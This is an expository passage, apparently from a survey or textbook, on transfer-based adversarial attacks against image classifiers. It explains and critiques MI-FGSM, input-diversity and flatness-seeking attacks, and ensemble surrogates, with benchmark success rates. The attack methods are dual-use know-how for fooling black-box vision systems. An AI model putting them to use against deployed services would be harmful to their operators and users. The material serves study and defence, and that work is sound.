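The direction counts are averages over inputs, and the most vulnerable digits had more than 200 directions. If 44 orthogonal directions all have the same cosine with the surrogate's gradient, that cosine is at most 1/√44, or about 0.15. So a perturbation can have a small cosine with a network's own gradient and still fool it, which helps explain how a perturbation computed on one network can fool another with a different gradient.

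The convolutional networks shared far fewer directions, about one in seven, but random mixtures of the surrogate's directions fooled the victim 63 per cent of the time. Counting only directions that work on their own therefore understates how much the two networks share. The perturbation budget was also large, since moving a digit a distance of about 4 towards the nearest test digit of another class was already enough, on average, to change a logistic regression's answer.

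Tramèr and colleagues then measured distances to decision boundaries over the whole MNIST test set, which gives much broader evidence than a single fish image. From each digit, they moved in a straight line until a model's prediction changed, and recorded the distance. They compared these distances for a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network in three directions: towards the nearest digit of another class, along an adversarial perturbation, and towards a random image that the model assigned to another class.

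For most pairs of models, the gap between their boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to the first model's boundary, whichever kind of line the researchers followed. The main exception was the adversarial direction computed on the support vector machine, where the gaps were much larger. When both models were neural networks, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the digit in the adversarial direction, and the gap was 0.32. An attacker who goes about 20 per cent further than needed to fool the surrogate will therefore usually fool the victim too.

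Adversarial training of the victim widened this gap only to 0.63, and the total of 2.27 was still well within the budget of 5. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the apparent strength of such defences against white-box attacks to gradient masking, in which the training makes the gradient a poor guide for the attacker but leaves the boundary in roughly the same place. A perturbation from an undefended surrogate can therefore still cross it.

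### Shared directions from the data alone

If separately trained models share weak directions, the cause may be the data they have in common. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with a perturbation that requires no surrogate model. For a classifier that separates 3s from 7s, they computed the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, then moved each digit a distance of 4 along it, towards the other class. The altered digits are readable, though some show a faint trace of the other digit.

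A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 39 per cent, a quadratic classifier's from 99.3 to 51, and a fully connected network's from 99.3 to 43. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from 99.9 to 76 per cent. On the Drebin malware data, a perturbation built in the same way changed fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average and reduced accuracy from more than 94 per cent to 65 for a linear model and 72 for a neural network. None of these perturbations used any model's gradient, so the weakness they exploit must come from something all the models had learned about the classes.

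Two models can both be accurate but fragile without sharing the same weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues built an example by altering two pixels in the centre of each 3 and each 7, so that the pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. The product of the two pixels identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic classifier can compute this product, but a linear classifier can't, so it ignores the two pixels and relies on the shape of the digit.

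Before the alteration, more than 60 per cent of attacks transferred between the linear and quadratic classifiers. Afterwards, ordinary gradient perturbations fooled only the linear classifier. Flipping the sign of the two pixels fooled only the quadratic one. Both classifiers were still accurate and easy to attack, which shows that transfer is not inevitable. However, the example is artificial, and an attacker could still fool both models by combining the two perturbations.

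### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) develops the idea that classifiers share weaknesses because they learn from the same data. It defines a feature as any function f that computes a number from an image x, with an average of zero. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and so helps to predict the class. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker applies the most harmful perturbation within the budget to each image.

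Some features help to classify ordinary images but are not robust, because a small perturbation can reverse them. People may not notice these features, but training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label. Two networks trained on similar data are therefore likely to use many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses these features will fool both.

The two-class model behind the theory shows how the data can determine a classifier's gradient. Both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, one with mean μ and the other with mean −μ. The best classifier classifies a point x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so its gradient lies along Σ⁻¹μ, which depends only on the data.

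Suppose a classifier uses two independent coordinates. The first averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, and has a variance of 1. The second averages only +0.1 or −0.1, but its variance is 0.0025. Dividing each average by its variance gives weights of 1 and 40. An average member of the positive class has a score of 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. If an attacker lowers the second coordinate by 0.2, the score drops to −3 and the predicted class changes. The second coordinate is the more reliable guide to the class but also the easier one to reverse. Classifiers trained on different samples would therefore share the weakness, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued for linear models. Adversarial training in effect adds variance to the learned model, which reduces the weight of the second coordinate.

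To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and used it to make a new training set. They perturbed each image by at most 0.5 in L2 norm so that the network would assign it to the next class in the list, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a cat still looked like a cat but was labelled "deer". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with the correct labels.

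The new network classified 43.7 per cent correctly, although to a person every label in its training set was wrong. If it had learned what cats look like from these pictures, it would have called ordinary cats deer and scored close to zero, so it must have learned something about real deer from the perturbations. When the researchers chose the new class at random, so that the visible content no longer matched any particular wrong label, accuracy was 63.3 per cent. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals and a budget of 3, the corresponding figures were 64.4 and 87.9 per cent.

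A control experiment supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the next-class version on CIFAR-10 with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on fragile features. The new network trained on these images classified only 5.8 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. When they also shifted the test labels by one class, it scored 65.5 per cent, so it had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

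They also tried the reverse, making a training set that contained mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. A new network trained on this set in the ordinary way kept 48.2 per cent accuracy under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5 per cent for a network trained the same way on the original images.

To study transfer, they trained five architectures on the next-class images made with the ResNet-50. They compared each architecture's accuracy on ordinary test images with how often attacks from the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. Attacks, including targeted ones, succeeded more often on the architectures that reached higher accuracy. The theory predicts this if those architectures use the same fragile features as the ResNet-50. But five points can show only a rough trend, and a general similarity to the ResNet-50 could raise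 both numbers, so the result may not show which features the networks share.

### Objections to the shared-features account

The online journal *Distill* published several responses to this work in August 2019. Gabriel Goh pointed out that perturbations might also carry a little information about robust features, and found that this could explain a small part of the accuracy in the random-class experiment. This objection applies less to the next-class experiment, because the robust features in its images belong to the wrong class.

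Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn to classify ordinary test images from a training set of unaltered images whose labels are all wrong. He concluded that the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are a special case of learning from errors. This weakens any argument that relies on their results being surprising, because good accuracy after training on wrong labels doesn't require adversarial perturbations. But in the next-class experiment, each image is labeled with the class after its true one, so without the perturbations a network would learn the wrong names. The information that lets it learn the right names must therefore be in the perturbed pixels.

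Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, asked whether all adversarial examples rely on shared features. He perturbed CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 8/255, so that one ResNet-18 would predict a target class while ten others, trained from different random weights, would still predict the correct class. The images fooled the first network 98.6 per cent of the time, but a newly trained network assigned only 0.8 per cent of them to the target class, compared with 52.1 per cent for images made with the ordinary iterative attack.

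Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with these images. The new network classified only 2.5 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7 per cent after training on images from the ordinary attack. It had learned nothing useful about the real classes from the perturbations that did not transfer.

He also constructed a task of telling nearly black images from nearly white ones, and argues that its data has no fragile features. A simple linear classifier can do this while resisting very large perturbations. But overfitting made a ResNet-18 fragile on the same task. He gave 10 per cent of the training images the wrong label and trained the network until it fitted almost all of them, after which changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image.

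Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They took Nakkiran's first experiment as support for their account of transfer, since classifiers could not learn from the perturbations that failed to transfer, and his result fell on the trend line of their five architectures. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, likewise describes even the sceptics in the *Distill* exchange as replicating and extending the original findings. That is fair for transfer, but Nakkiran did refute the broader reading that every adversarial example is a feature of the data.

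The cause of adversarial examples is still debated. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that they arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. This explanation would also have to account for transfer, for example by showing that separately trained networks overlap their features in similar ways.

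Nakkiran's attack also helps explain the low cosines. It leaves out the directions that the other ten networks respond to, yet still fools the first network almost every time. A network's gradient can therefore contain a large part specific to that network, which lowers its cosine with every other network's gradient, and a smaller part that comes from the data and lets attacks transfer to other networks.

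## What does momentum add to an iterative attack?

An attacker wants to follow the part of the surrogate's gradient that other networks share, but I-FGSM can't separate it from the rest. Each step uses only the gradient at the current image, so anything peculiar to the surrogate at that point enters the perturbation. Dong and colleagues replaced the current gradient with a running sum of all the gradients so far and called the attack the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, or MI-FGSM. Researchers had long used such sums, known as momentum, to speed up and stabilize the training of neural networks.

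### The running sum

The attack starts from the original image with an empty sum, g₀ = 0, and repeats two lines T times:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The first line computes the surrogate's input gradient at the current image and divides it by its L1 norm, so its absolute entries sum to 1. It then multiplies the old sum by the decay factor μ and adds the new gradient. Without the division, later gradients could outweigh earlier ones, because cross-entropy is nearly flat when the network assigns high probability to the correct class and steepens as that probability falls. I-FGSM doesn't need the division because taking the sign discards the gradient's length.

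The second line moves every pixel by α in the direction of the sum's sign. Dong and colleagues set α = ε/T, so T steps cannot move a pixel by more than the budget ε.

Take an image of two pixels, a decay of 1 and three gradients whose absolute entries already add up to 1:

| Step | Gradient | I-FGSM moves | Running sum | MI-FGSM moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (+α, +α) | (0.6, 0.4) | (+α, +α) |
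| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) | (+α, −α) | (1.3, 0.1) | (+α, +α) |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.2) | (+α, +α) | (2.1, 0.3) | (+α, +α) |

At the second step I-FGSM reverses the second pixel and undoes what it did at the first. MI-FGSM never does, because the 0.4 in its sum outweighs the −0.3. With ε = 3α, I-FGSM ends at (ε, ε/3) and MI-FGSM at (ε, ε). (In a real attack the third gradients would differ, since by then the two methods have reached different images.)

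The decay μ determines how much past gradients count. In the example, MI-FGSM avoids the reversal only if 0.4μ exceeds 0.3, which requires μ above 0.75. At μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM. At μ = 1 all gradients count equally, and above 1 the oldest count most. With μ = 2, the first of ten gradients has just over half of the total weight. If μ is very large, nearly every pixel moves in its initial direction at all ten steps, which produces almost the same image as FGSM. MI-FGSM therefore lies between I-FGSM and FGSM. Dong and colleagues tried decays from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and found that transfer rose to a single peak at about 1.0.

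### Results on the networks of 2017

For their experiments they chose 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all their networks classified correctly, a budget of 16 levels out of 255, ten steps and a decay of 1. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the success rates were:

| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
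| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

These victim networks are now dated, but across all twelve pairs of different, normally trained networks, MI-FGSM succeeded 1.8 to 3 times as often as I-FGSM, and its success rate on the surrogate was almost as high. FGSM beat I-FGSM on ten of the twelve pairs, so the transfer advantage of single-step attacks that Kurakin and colleagues had noticed is a strong tendency but doesn't always hold. Both exceptions had Inception-v3 as the victim.

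Momentum helped much less against networks with adversarial training. Even attacks made with the best single surrogate fooled the most resistant of these networks on only 15.7 per cent of images.

Momentum also does little for targeted attacks from one surrogate. In the 2025 conference paper *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues ran ten steps of MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. ResNet-50 assigned 98.1 per cent of the resulting images to the target class. DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, did so for 0.2 per cent, and the other seven victim models did so for none.

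### Overfitting to one surrogate

Dong and colleagues describe the older attacks using terms from model training. FGSM underfits the surrogate because it assumes the loss is linear over a long step, while I-FGSM overfits it by climbing greedily to the nearest local maximum. They identify these poor maxima with the holes that Liu and colleagues drew, which are small regions where one network misclassifies the input and the others don't.

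If overfitting is the problem, taking more steps should make it worse. With a single step of length ε, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are both the same as FGSM, which fools Inception-v4 on 28.2 per cent of images. As the number of steps grew to ten, I-FGSM's success rate on other networks did gradually fall, while MI-FGSM's stayed high.

Crafting an adversarial example can be compared to training a network. The pixels that the attacker adjusts correspond to the weights, the surrogates to the training data, and the victims to the test data, so transfer is a kind of generalisation. Attacking one surrogate is like training on a single example, so overfitting is to be expected.

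Dong and colleagues suggested that other techniques for improving generalisation should also improve transfer. The suggestion was fruitful, since most later attacks borrow from training in this way. But it still rests on an analogy, because theories of generalisation usually assume that training and test data are drawn at random from the same source, whereas an attacker uses whichever surrogates are available and has no control over the victim model.

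### Steadier steps or longer perturbations?

To find out why momentum helps, Dong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between successive updates, averaged over the 1,000 images, and found it was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. They argue that steadier updates move the image past the small regions where only the surrogate misclassifies it.

The measurement confirms that momentum works as designed, but it can't show why momentum helps attacks transfer, because a running sum of gradients changes slowly by construction. With a decay of 1, for example, the tenth gradient is only one of ten equally weighted terms.

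They also briefly mention a rival explanation, that steady updates make the perturbation longer in L2 norm and a longer perturbation may transfer better. In the two-pixel example, both attacks keep within ε on each pixel, but I-FGSM's perturbation has length 1.05ε and MI-FGSM's has length 1.41ε, because pixels that move back and forth end up changed by less than ε.

Perturbation length can't be the whole explanation. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε, so no perturbation within the budget is longer, yet it fooled Inception-v4 much less often than MI-FGSM did. Length may still account for some of MI-FGSM's lead over I-FGSM. Stretching I-FGSM's perturbations to the length of MI-FGSM's and measuring the remaining gap would test this directly.

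A third way to understand momentum uses the division of the gradient into common and private parts. Suppose the common part stays the same from one point to the next while the private part changes at random. Adding up gradients then strengthens the common part, and the private parts largely cancel. If each gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the common direction, the average of ten gradients has a cosine of 0.30 and the average of twenty 0.41. The private parts of real gradients at neighbouring points also resemble each other, so the actual gain must be smaller. The calculation still suggests that an attacker should next try collecting more gradients per step and making them as different as possible.

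### Looking ahead and looking around

The first refinement of MI-FGSM changes only where the attack computes the gradient. NI-FGSM borrows from Nesterov's accelerated gradient, an optimisation method of 1983. Since the running sum will carry the image onward in any case, the attack computes the gradient at the point where it expects to arrive:

x̃ₜ = xₜ + α · μ · gₜ

The look-ahead lets the attack respond to a change in slope one step early. As written, though, the formula hardly moves the image, because the absolute entries of an L1-normalised gradient add up to only 1 across the roughly 150,000 values in an ImageNet picture. The look-ahead matters only if the attack divides each gradient by the mean of its absolute entries instead of their sum. MI-FGSM gives the same result either way, because scaling the gradients doesn't change the sign of the update.

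GI-FGSM addresses a different weakness. The sum starts empty, so MI-FGSM's first step is no steadier than I-FGSM's. According to Wang and colleagues, whose 2026 benchmark covers all these methods, GI-FGSM first takes several large steps only to fill the sum, then begins the attack.

Both changes still rely on one gradient per step. Variance tuning, the method of VMI-FGSM, samples a set of random points around the current image and computes the surrogate's gradient at each. The correction is the average of these gradients minus the gradient at the image itself:

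V(x) = average of ∇J over points near x − ∇J(x)

According to *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), VMI-FGSM adds a correction V from the previous step to the current gradient. This correction is the average gradient around the previous point minus the gradient at that point. If the attack used V(x) from the current point instead, the two copies of ∇J(x) would cancel, leaving only the neighbourhood average.

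In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024) ran VMI-FGSM with 20 points per step, sampled from a large neighbourhood around the current image. Each point could differ from that image by up to 1.5ε on every pixel, which is 24 levels when the budget ε is 16. The attack needs about 200 gradient computations per image, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM.

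Two other attacks choose and use the points differently. EMI-FGSM spaces them along the direction of the previous step's average gradient. The gradient relevance attack (GRA) samples points around the image and uses their average gradient to correct the current one. It also takes smaller steps on pixels whose update keeps changing sign between iterations, which directly addresses the reversal in the two-pixel example.

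### Transformed copies

A standard remedy for a shortage of training data is to add altered copies of the existing images. Input-diversity attacks similarly compute the surrogate's gradient on transformed versions of the image under attack, so that the perturbation can't depend on the exact position of every pixel.

DIM, one of the earliest, resizes the image at random and pads it back to its original size. SIM makes several copies of the image, divides their pixel values by 1, 2, 4 and so on, and averages their gradients. Admix blends in a small portion of a picture from another class. TIM optimises the perturbation over shifted copies without computing a gradient for each. If a network treats a shifted image much like the original, the gradient shifts with the image, so TIM computes one gradient and blurs it with a Gaussian kernel, which approximates the average over all the shifts.

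Wang and colleagues added different input transformations to MI-FGSM, one at a time, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. MI-FGSM alone had an average success rate of 38.3 per cent across all the models and defences they tested. SIM raised the average to 47.9 per cent, DIM to 49.6 and Admix to 56.6. TIM raised it only to 38.8 per cent, because it did better against some defences but worse against several vision transformers. The best of these attacks, OPS, combines transformations with random perturbations and averaged 91.2 per cent.

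### Flat regions of the loss

Attacks can also borrow the idea of flatness from training. Researchers have long suspected that a network generalises better if its weights lie in a flat region, where small changes to them hardly alter the loss. The counterpart for an attacker is a flat maximum, which is an adversarial image whose neighbours also have a high loss.

An example with two peaks in the surrogate's loss shows why this might help. At a distance d from the top, the loss is 10 − 2d² on the narrow peak and 8 − d²/2 on the broad one. An attacker who looks only at the surrogate prefers the narrow peak. If the victim's loss has the same shape but is shifted sideways by 2, the image at the top of the narrow peak has a loss of only 2 on the victim, while the image at the top of the broad peak has a loss of 6. With a shift of 1, however, the victim's losses are 8 and 7.5, so the narrow peak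 is still the better choice. Whether the broad peak is better depends on how far the two models differ and how much surrogate loss the attacker gives up by choosing it.

Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) searches for a broad peak by maximising the lowest loss in the neighbourhood:

max over x′ within ε of x, min over x″ within ξ of x′, of J(x″, y)

At each step, RAP first finds the nearby point that is worst for the attacker and then raises the loss there. This inner search brings the total to about 2,500 gradient computations per image, according to Qiu and colleagues. PGN ("penalising gradient norm") randomly samples neighbouring points and subtracts a multiple of the gradient's length at those points from the loss, which steers the attack away from regions where the loss is steep. PGN needs about 400 gradient computations per image.

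Qiu and colleagues place both RAP and PGN in one framework. Their own attack looks for a neighbourhood where the loss has a high average and a low standard deviation. It first moves each sampled point a short way towards lower loss, reusing gradients from earlier steps to limit the attack to 200 computations. If the attack samples only one point, the standard deviation is zero, and with a wide enough search for that point's worst position the method becomes RAP. If the attack doesn't move the sampled points and the neighbourhood is small, the loss there is nearly linear and its standard deviation is proportional to the gradient's length, so the method becomes PGN. Wang and colleagues list the attack under its later name, maximin expected flatness (MEF).

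Their benchmark gives these averages for attacks from ResNet-50:

| Attack | What it does | Average success rate | Without the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | Ten steps | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | Running sum of gradients | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| NI-FGSM | Running sum with look-ahead | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| GNP | Penalty on the gradient's length at the current image | 43.6% | 38.9% |
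| GI-FGSM | Running sum filled in advance | 44.7% | 40.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | Correction from random neighbours | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| RAP | Worst-case neighbour | 53.6% | 49.8% |
| EMI-FGSM | Average along the previous direction | 54.7% | 50.9% |
| GRA | Average over neighbours, damped sign changes | 67.9% | 65.4% |
| PGN | Penalty on the gradient's length at neighbours | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| MEF | High and even loss over a neighbourhood | 77.5% | 75.7% |

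The published averages include the white-box success rate on ResNet-50, the surrogate. The last column excludes it. The ranking stays the same, but I-FGSM now trails FGSM by 7 points instead of 2.6, because its near-perfect score on the surrogate no longer raises its average.

### Does flatness cause transfer?

The two attacks at the bottom of the table aim for flat maxima, and Wang and colleagues conclude that flatness tends to improve transfer. Qiu and colleagues had already measured this relation directly for nine attacks. They sampled 100 points around each of 100 adversarial images and recorded the standard deviation and average slope of the surrogate's loss. Flatter attacks transferred better. The rank correlation between slope and transfer was −0.90 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and −0.87 with Inception-v3. For the standard deviation, they report −0.92 and −1, but their printed values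 give −0.88 and −0.95.

The relation between flatness and transfer is more uneven than rank correlations suggest. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, RAP's adversarial images lay in regions more than five times as flat as VMI-FGSM's, with slopes of 0.065 and 0.349, but the two attacks transferred almost equally well, at 79.6 and 79.3 per cent. RAP's images were also in flatter regions than PGN's, which had a slope of 0.100, but PGN transferred at 89.4 per cent. The same order held with Inception-v3. A low slope therefore does not guarantee a high transfer rate. When flatness was measured by standard deviation, the nine attacks differed by less than 4 per cent, while their transfer rates ranged from 58 to 94 per cent.

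Flatness scores are also hard to compare between attacks. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) measures flatness by absolute changes in loss, so an attack that drives the loss higher will seem less flat for that reason alone. The paper therefore recommends comparing an attack only with a modified version of itself. Its own modification, LI-Boost, made every attack tested both flatter and more transferable, which is better evidence than a comparison of nine unrelated methods. But LI-Boost is designed to increase local invariance, not flatness, so the flatness could be a by-product.

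The main difficulty is that attacks that seek flat regions also average many gradients. The average gradient over a neighbourhood is the gradient of the average loss there, so an attack that follows it climbs a smoothed version of the surrogate's loss. In the example of the two peaks, the average loss over all points within 3 of the top is 4 for the narrow peak and 6.5 for the broad one. Averaging therefore leads to flat regions even when the attack isn't designed to seek them. It also cancels parts of the gradient that are specific to the surrogate, which would help transfer whether or not the loss surface is flat.

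In the benchmark, PGN's average is 27 points higher than GNP's. Both attacks penalise the length of the gradient, but GNP does so at the current image and PGN at sampled neighbours. GRA samples neighbours without this penalty, and its average is within 3 points of PGN's. This suggests that most of the gain comes from the sampling, although the attacks differ in other respects too.

Niu and colleagues compared sampling methods in more detail, again using ResNet-50 as the source model. On eight other models, MI-FGSM had an average success rate of 28.6 per cent. Averaging the gradients at random nearby points raised this to 63.7 per cent. They then placed each sampled point at a random distance along the sum of the gradients already sampled in that step, and the rate fell to 58.8 per cent, although the loss surface became steadier. The sampled gradients had become very similar, so each new one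 added little. When they placed each point along only the previous gradient, the gradients were less alike and the success rate was 79.9 per cent. This fits the idea that averaging cancels the model-specific parts of the gradients best when the gradients differ.

This doesn't rule out flatness, because the last method also found maxima that were both flat and high. Niu and colleagues argue that earlier methods neglected height. PGN, for example, flattens the surface further than random sampling does but reaches a lower peak. In their own results, however, PGN still averaged 73.8 per cent on the same eight models, 10 points more than random sampling. This comparison is probably the best evidence for a causal role of flatness, though PGN's extra gradient computations and different sampling may account for part of the gap.

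Zhang, Wang and colleagues think that existing measures of flatness miss an important distinction. They call a region deceptively flat if the loss is level close to the adversarial image but changes sharply around it. Methods that look only at the length of nearby gradients, such as PGN, may settle in such regions. Their attack adds two quantities, the largest rise or fall in loss within the neighbourhood and the largest gradient, and it transferred better than six earlier attacks. The idea is plausible, but if researchers can call a flat region deceptive just because its images transfer badly, no result can count as evidence against flatness. The claim is testable only if researchers can identify deceptive regions from a measurement on the surrogate before they test transfer.

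*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which introduced PGN, acknowledged that a theoretical account of flatness and transfer was still lacking, and Qiu and colleagues said much the same a year later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues offer a guarantee that combines a bound on the surrogate's loss near the adversarial image with a theorem about how models generalise to new kinds of data. To get from loss to success rates, they assume that an attack succeeds less often on models where it raises the loss less, and they support this with results on seven victim models. But this assumption is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show whether the victim's loss is high in regions where the surrogate's loss is flat.

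*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) addresses this gap with a bound that has a separate term for the discrepancy between surrogate and victim. Flatness improves the guarantee once that discrepancy is controlled, and the paper reports that experiments with its sharpness penalty support this. Likewise, in the two-peak example, the broad peak was better only for some shifts. An attacker with one surrogate can measure how flat the surrogate's loss is but cannot know how much the victim's loss differs from it.

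## What is gained by attacking several surrogates at once?

An attacker with one surrogate can't tell which parts of the surrogate's loss surface the victim shares. With several, the attacker can search for a perturbation that works on all of them and hope it also works on a network outside the group. Liu and colleagues devised such an attack because single surrogates had failed at targeted transfer, where the attacker wants the victim to output a particular wrong class.

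They used the same five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs as in their comparison of gradients. For each photograph they picked by hand a target class remote from the true one, such as "window screen" for a viaduct. They then altered the photograph over 100 steps of Adam, a common optimiser, to lower one network's cross-entropy loss for that class. This network, the surrogate, assigned every resulting image to the target class, but the other four did so for only 0 to 4 per cent of the images. Larger perturbations raised this to 5 per cent at most. The untargeted version of the same attack fooled the other networks on 61 to 95 per cent of the photographs.

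An untargeted attack succeeds once the image leaves the region of the true class in any direction. A targeted attack must also move the image into one particular region out of the other 999, and a slight difference between two networks can leave the image outside that region.

### The ensemble attack

Suppose the attacker has K surrogates, and write p₁, …, p_K for the probabilities that they give to the target class at the perturbed image. The ensemble attack minimises

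−log(α₁p₁ + … + α_K p_K)

where the weights α add up to 1. This is the cross-entropy loss of an imaginary network whose output is the average of the surrogates' outputs.

Liu and colleagues held out each of their five networks in turn as the victim and attacked the other four with equal weights. In each of 100 steps, they computed an Adam update for every surrogate and moved the image by the sum of the four. The held-out networks assigned 11 to 46 per cent of the images to the target class. These perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 31 levels out of 255, nearly twice what a budget of 16 levels allows. But size does not explain the gain, because perturbations of the same size from single surrogates had reached only the 5 per cent mentioned above.

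Untargeted attacks improved too. Perturbations computed on four networks made the fifth misclassify 94 to 100 per cent of the photographs, with a root-mean-square change of about 17 levels instead of 23.

The researchers also sent their targeted images to Clarifai, a company whose image-labelling service used models, training data and labels unknown to them. Of the images computed on VGG-16 alone, 57 per cent received labels unrelated to the photograph, and 2 per cent received labels close to the target class. For images computed on four networks, the figures were 76 and 18 per cent. For instance, a pug with the target class "sea lion" received the labels "sea seal" and "ocean". The researchers judged closeness by eye, so the 18 per cent is rough.

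A single gradient step on the ensemble did not help. It put at most 1 per cent of the images in the target class, even on the surrogates themselves, so the attack failed before any transfer to another network. One step can only reach images on a straight line from the original, and such a line passes through few classes. In the plane that Liu and colleagues mapped around an image of an anemone fish, no network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 classes, and a target class chosen in advance is unlikely to be among them. An iterative attack can change direction at every step and so reach regions off the line.

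### Shared and private parts

The model of common and private parts that helped explain momentum also shows why averaging over surrogates should help. Scale the input gradient of each network to length 1 and suppose that it consists of two orthogonal parts:

gₖ = √ρ · c + √(1 − ρ) · rₖ

All networks share the direction c, and each network k also has its own direction rₖ, orthogonal to those of the other networks. The alignment of any two networks' gradients is then ρ.

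When the attacker averages K gradients, the shared part keeps its length of √ρ. The private parts point in unrelated directions, so the length of their average is only √((1 − ρ)/K). The cosine between the averaged gradient and the gradient of a new network is therefore

ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

| Alignment of two networks (ρ) | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 16 | K = 64 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
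| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

When the alignment is low, the cosine at first grows roughly with √K, so four surrogates almost double it. The limit is √ρ, because even a perfect estimate of the shared direction gives no information about the part of the victim's gradient that isn't shared. Networks with similar gradients gain proportionally less and approach their limit with fewer surrogates.

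If ρ is 0, the average gradient has a cosine of 1/√K with each surrogate's gradient and 0 with a new network's. To first order, the attack then harms every surrogate but not the new network. With two surrogates the cosine is 0.71, and Adam and colleagues' remark that an attacker can harm two models with orthogonal gradients at once applies to this case. With four it is 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, so a step along the average has half the effect on each surrogate that a step along its own gradient would have. This is not close to orthogonal, although Liu and colleagues suggested that the gradient of their four-network ensemble was almost orthogonal to each member's.

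On ImageNet an attacker can easily tolerate this loss. A sign perturbation with ε = 16/255 is at least ten times as long as the small perturbations that fooled single networks on every photograph. Under the straight-line estimate, an attacker could divide it among about a hundred networks with orthogonal gradients before its effect on each fell to that of a small perturbation. Real loss surfaces curve, so the figure is only an illustration, but it suggests that attackers seldom have trouble fooling the surrogates.

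The cosines that Liu and colleagues measured allow a rough test. The third column below gives the cosine between each victim's gradient and the average of the other four, calculated from the measured pairwise cosines. The last two columns give targeted success rates for perturbations of about 31 levels.

| Victim | Average cosine with one surrogate | Calculated cosine with the average of four | Best rate from one surrogate | Rate from four surrogates |
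|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.025 | 0.049 | 5% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.025 | 0.049 | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.023 | 0.044 | 2% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.013 | 0.024 | 1% | 11% |

The calculation ranks the victim models in nearly the right order, with the three ResNets first and GoogLeNet last. It can't explain the size of the gain, because the cosine only doubles while the success rate rises at least sevenfold. The cosines were also measured on untargeted gradients at the original photographs, and most of the attack takes place away from them.

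Liu and colleagues computed a targeted perturbation of the anemone fish on four surrogate networks, leaving out ResNet-101, and mapped all five networks' target regions in a plane containing that perturbation. The target regions of the four surrogates lined up closely. ResNet-101's was much smaller but had nearly the same centre. This suggests another reason to attack several surrogates at once. An image well inside all four surrogates' regions has a fair chance of also lying inside the fifth network's, whereas an attack on one network may stop anywhere within that network's region.

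### Which surrogates to add

The model assumes that the surrogates resemble the victim as much as they resemble each other. Often they don't, for example when all the surrogates are convolutional networks and the victim is a vision transformer. If the surrogates have an alignment of ρₛ with one another but only ρᵥ with the victim, the cosine becomes

ρᵥ / √(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)/K)

If the surrogates' gradients have an alignment of ρₛ = 0.30 with each other and ρᵥ = 0.05 with the victim's, averaging four of them raises the alignment with the victim to 0.07, and averaging more can't raise it above 0.09. Four surrogates would already reach 0.09 if their alignment with each other were only 0.05. Averaging doesn't remove the components that the surrogates share with each other but not with the victim. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture should therefore prefer surrogates that differ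 from each other.

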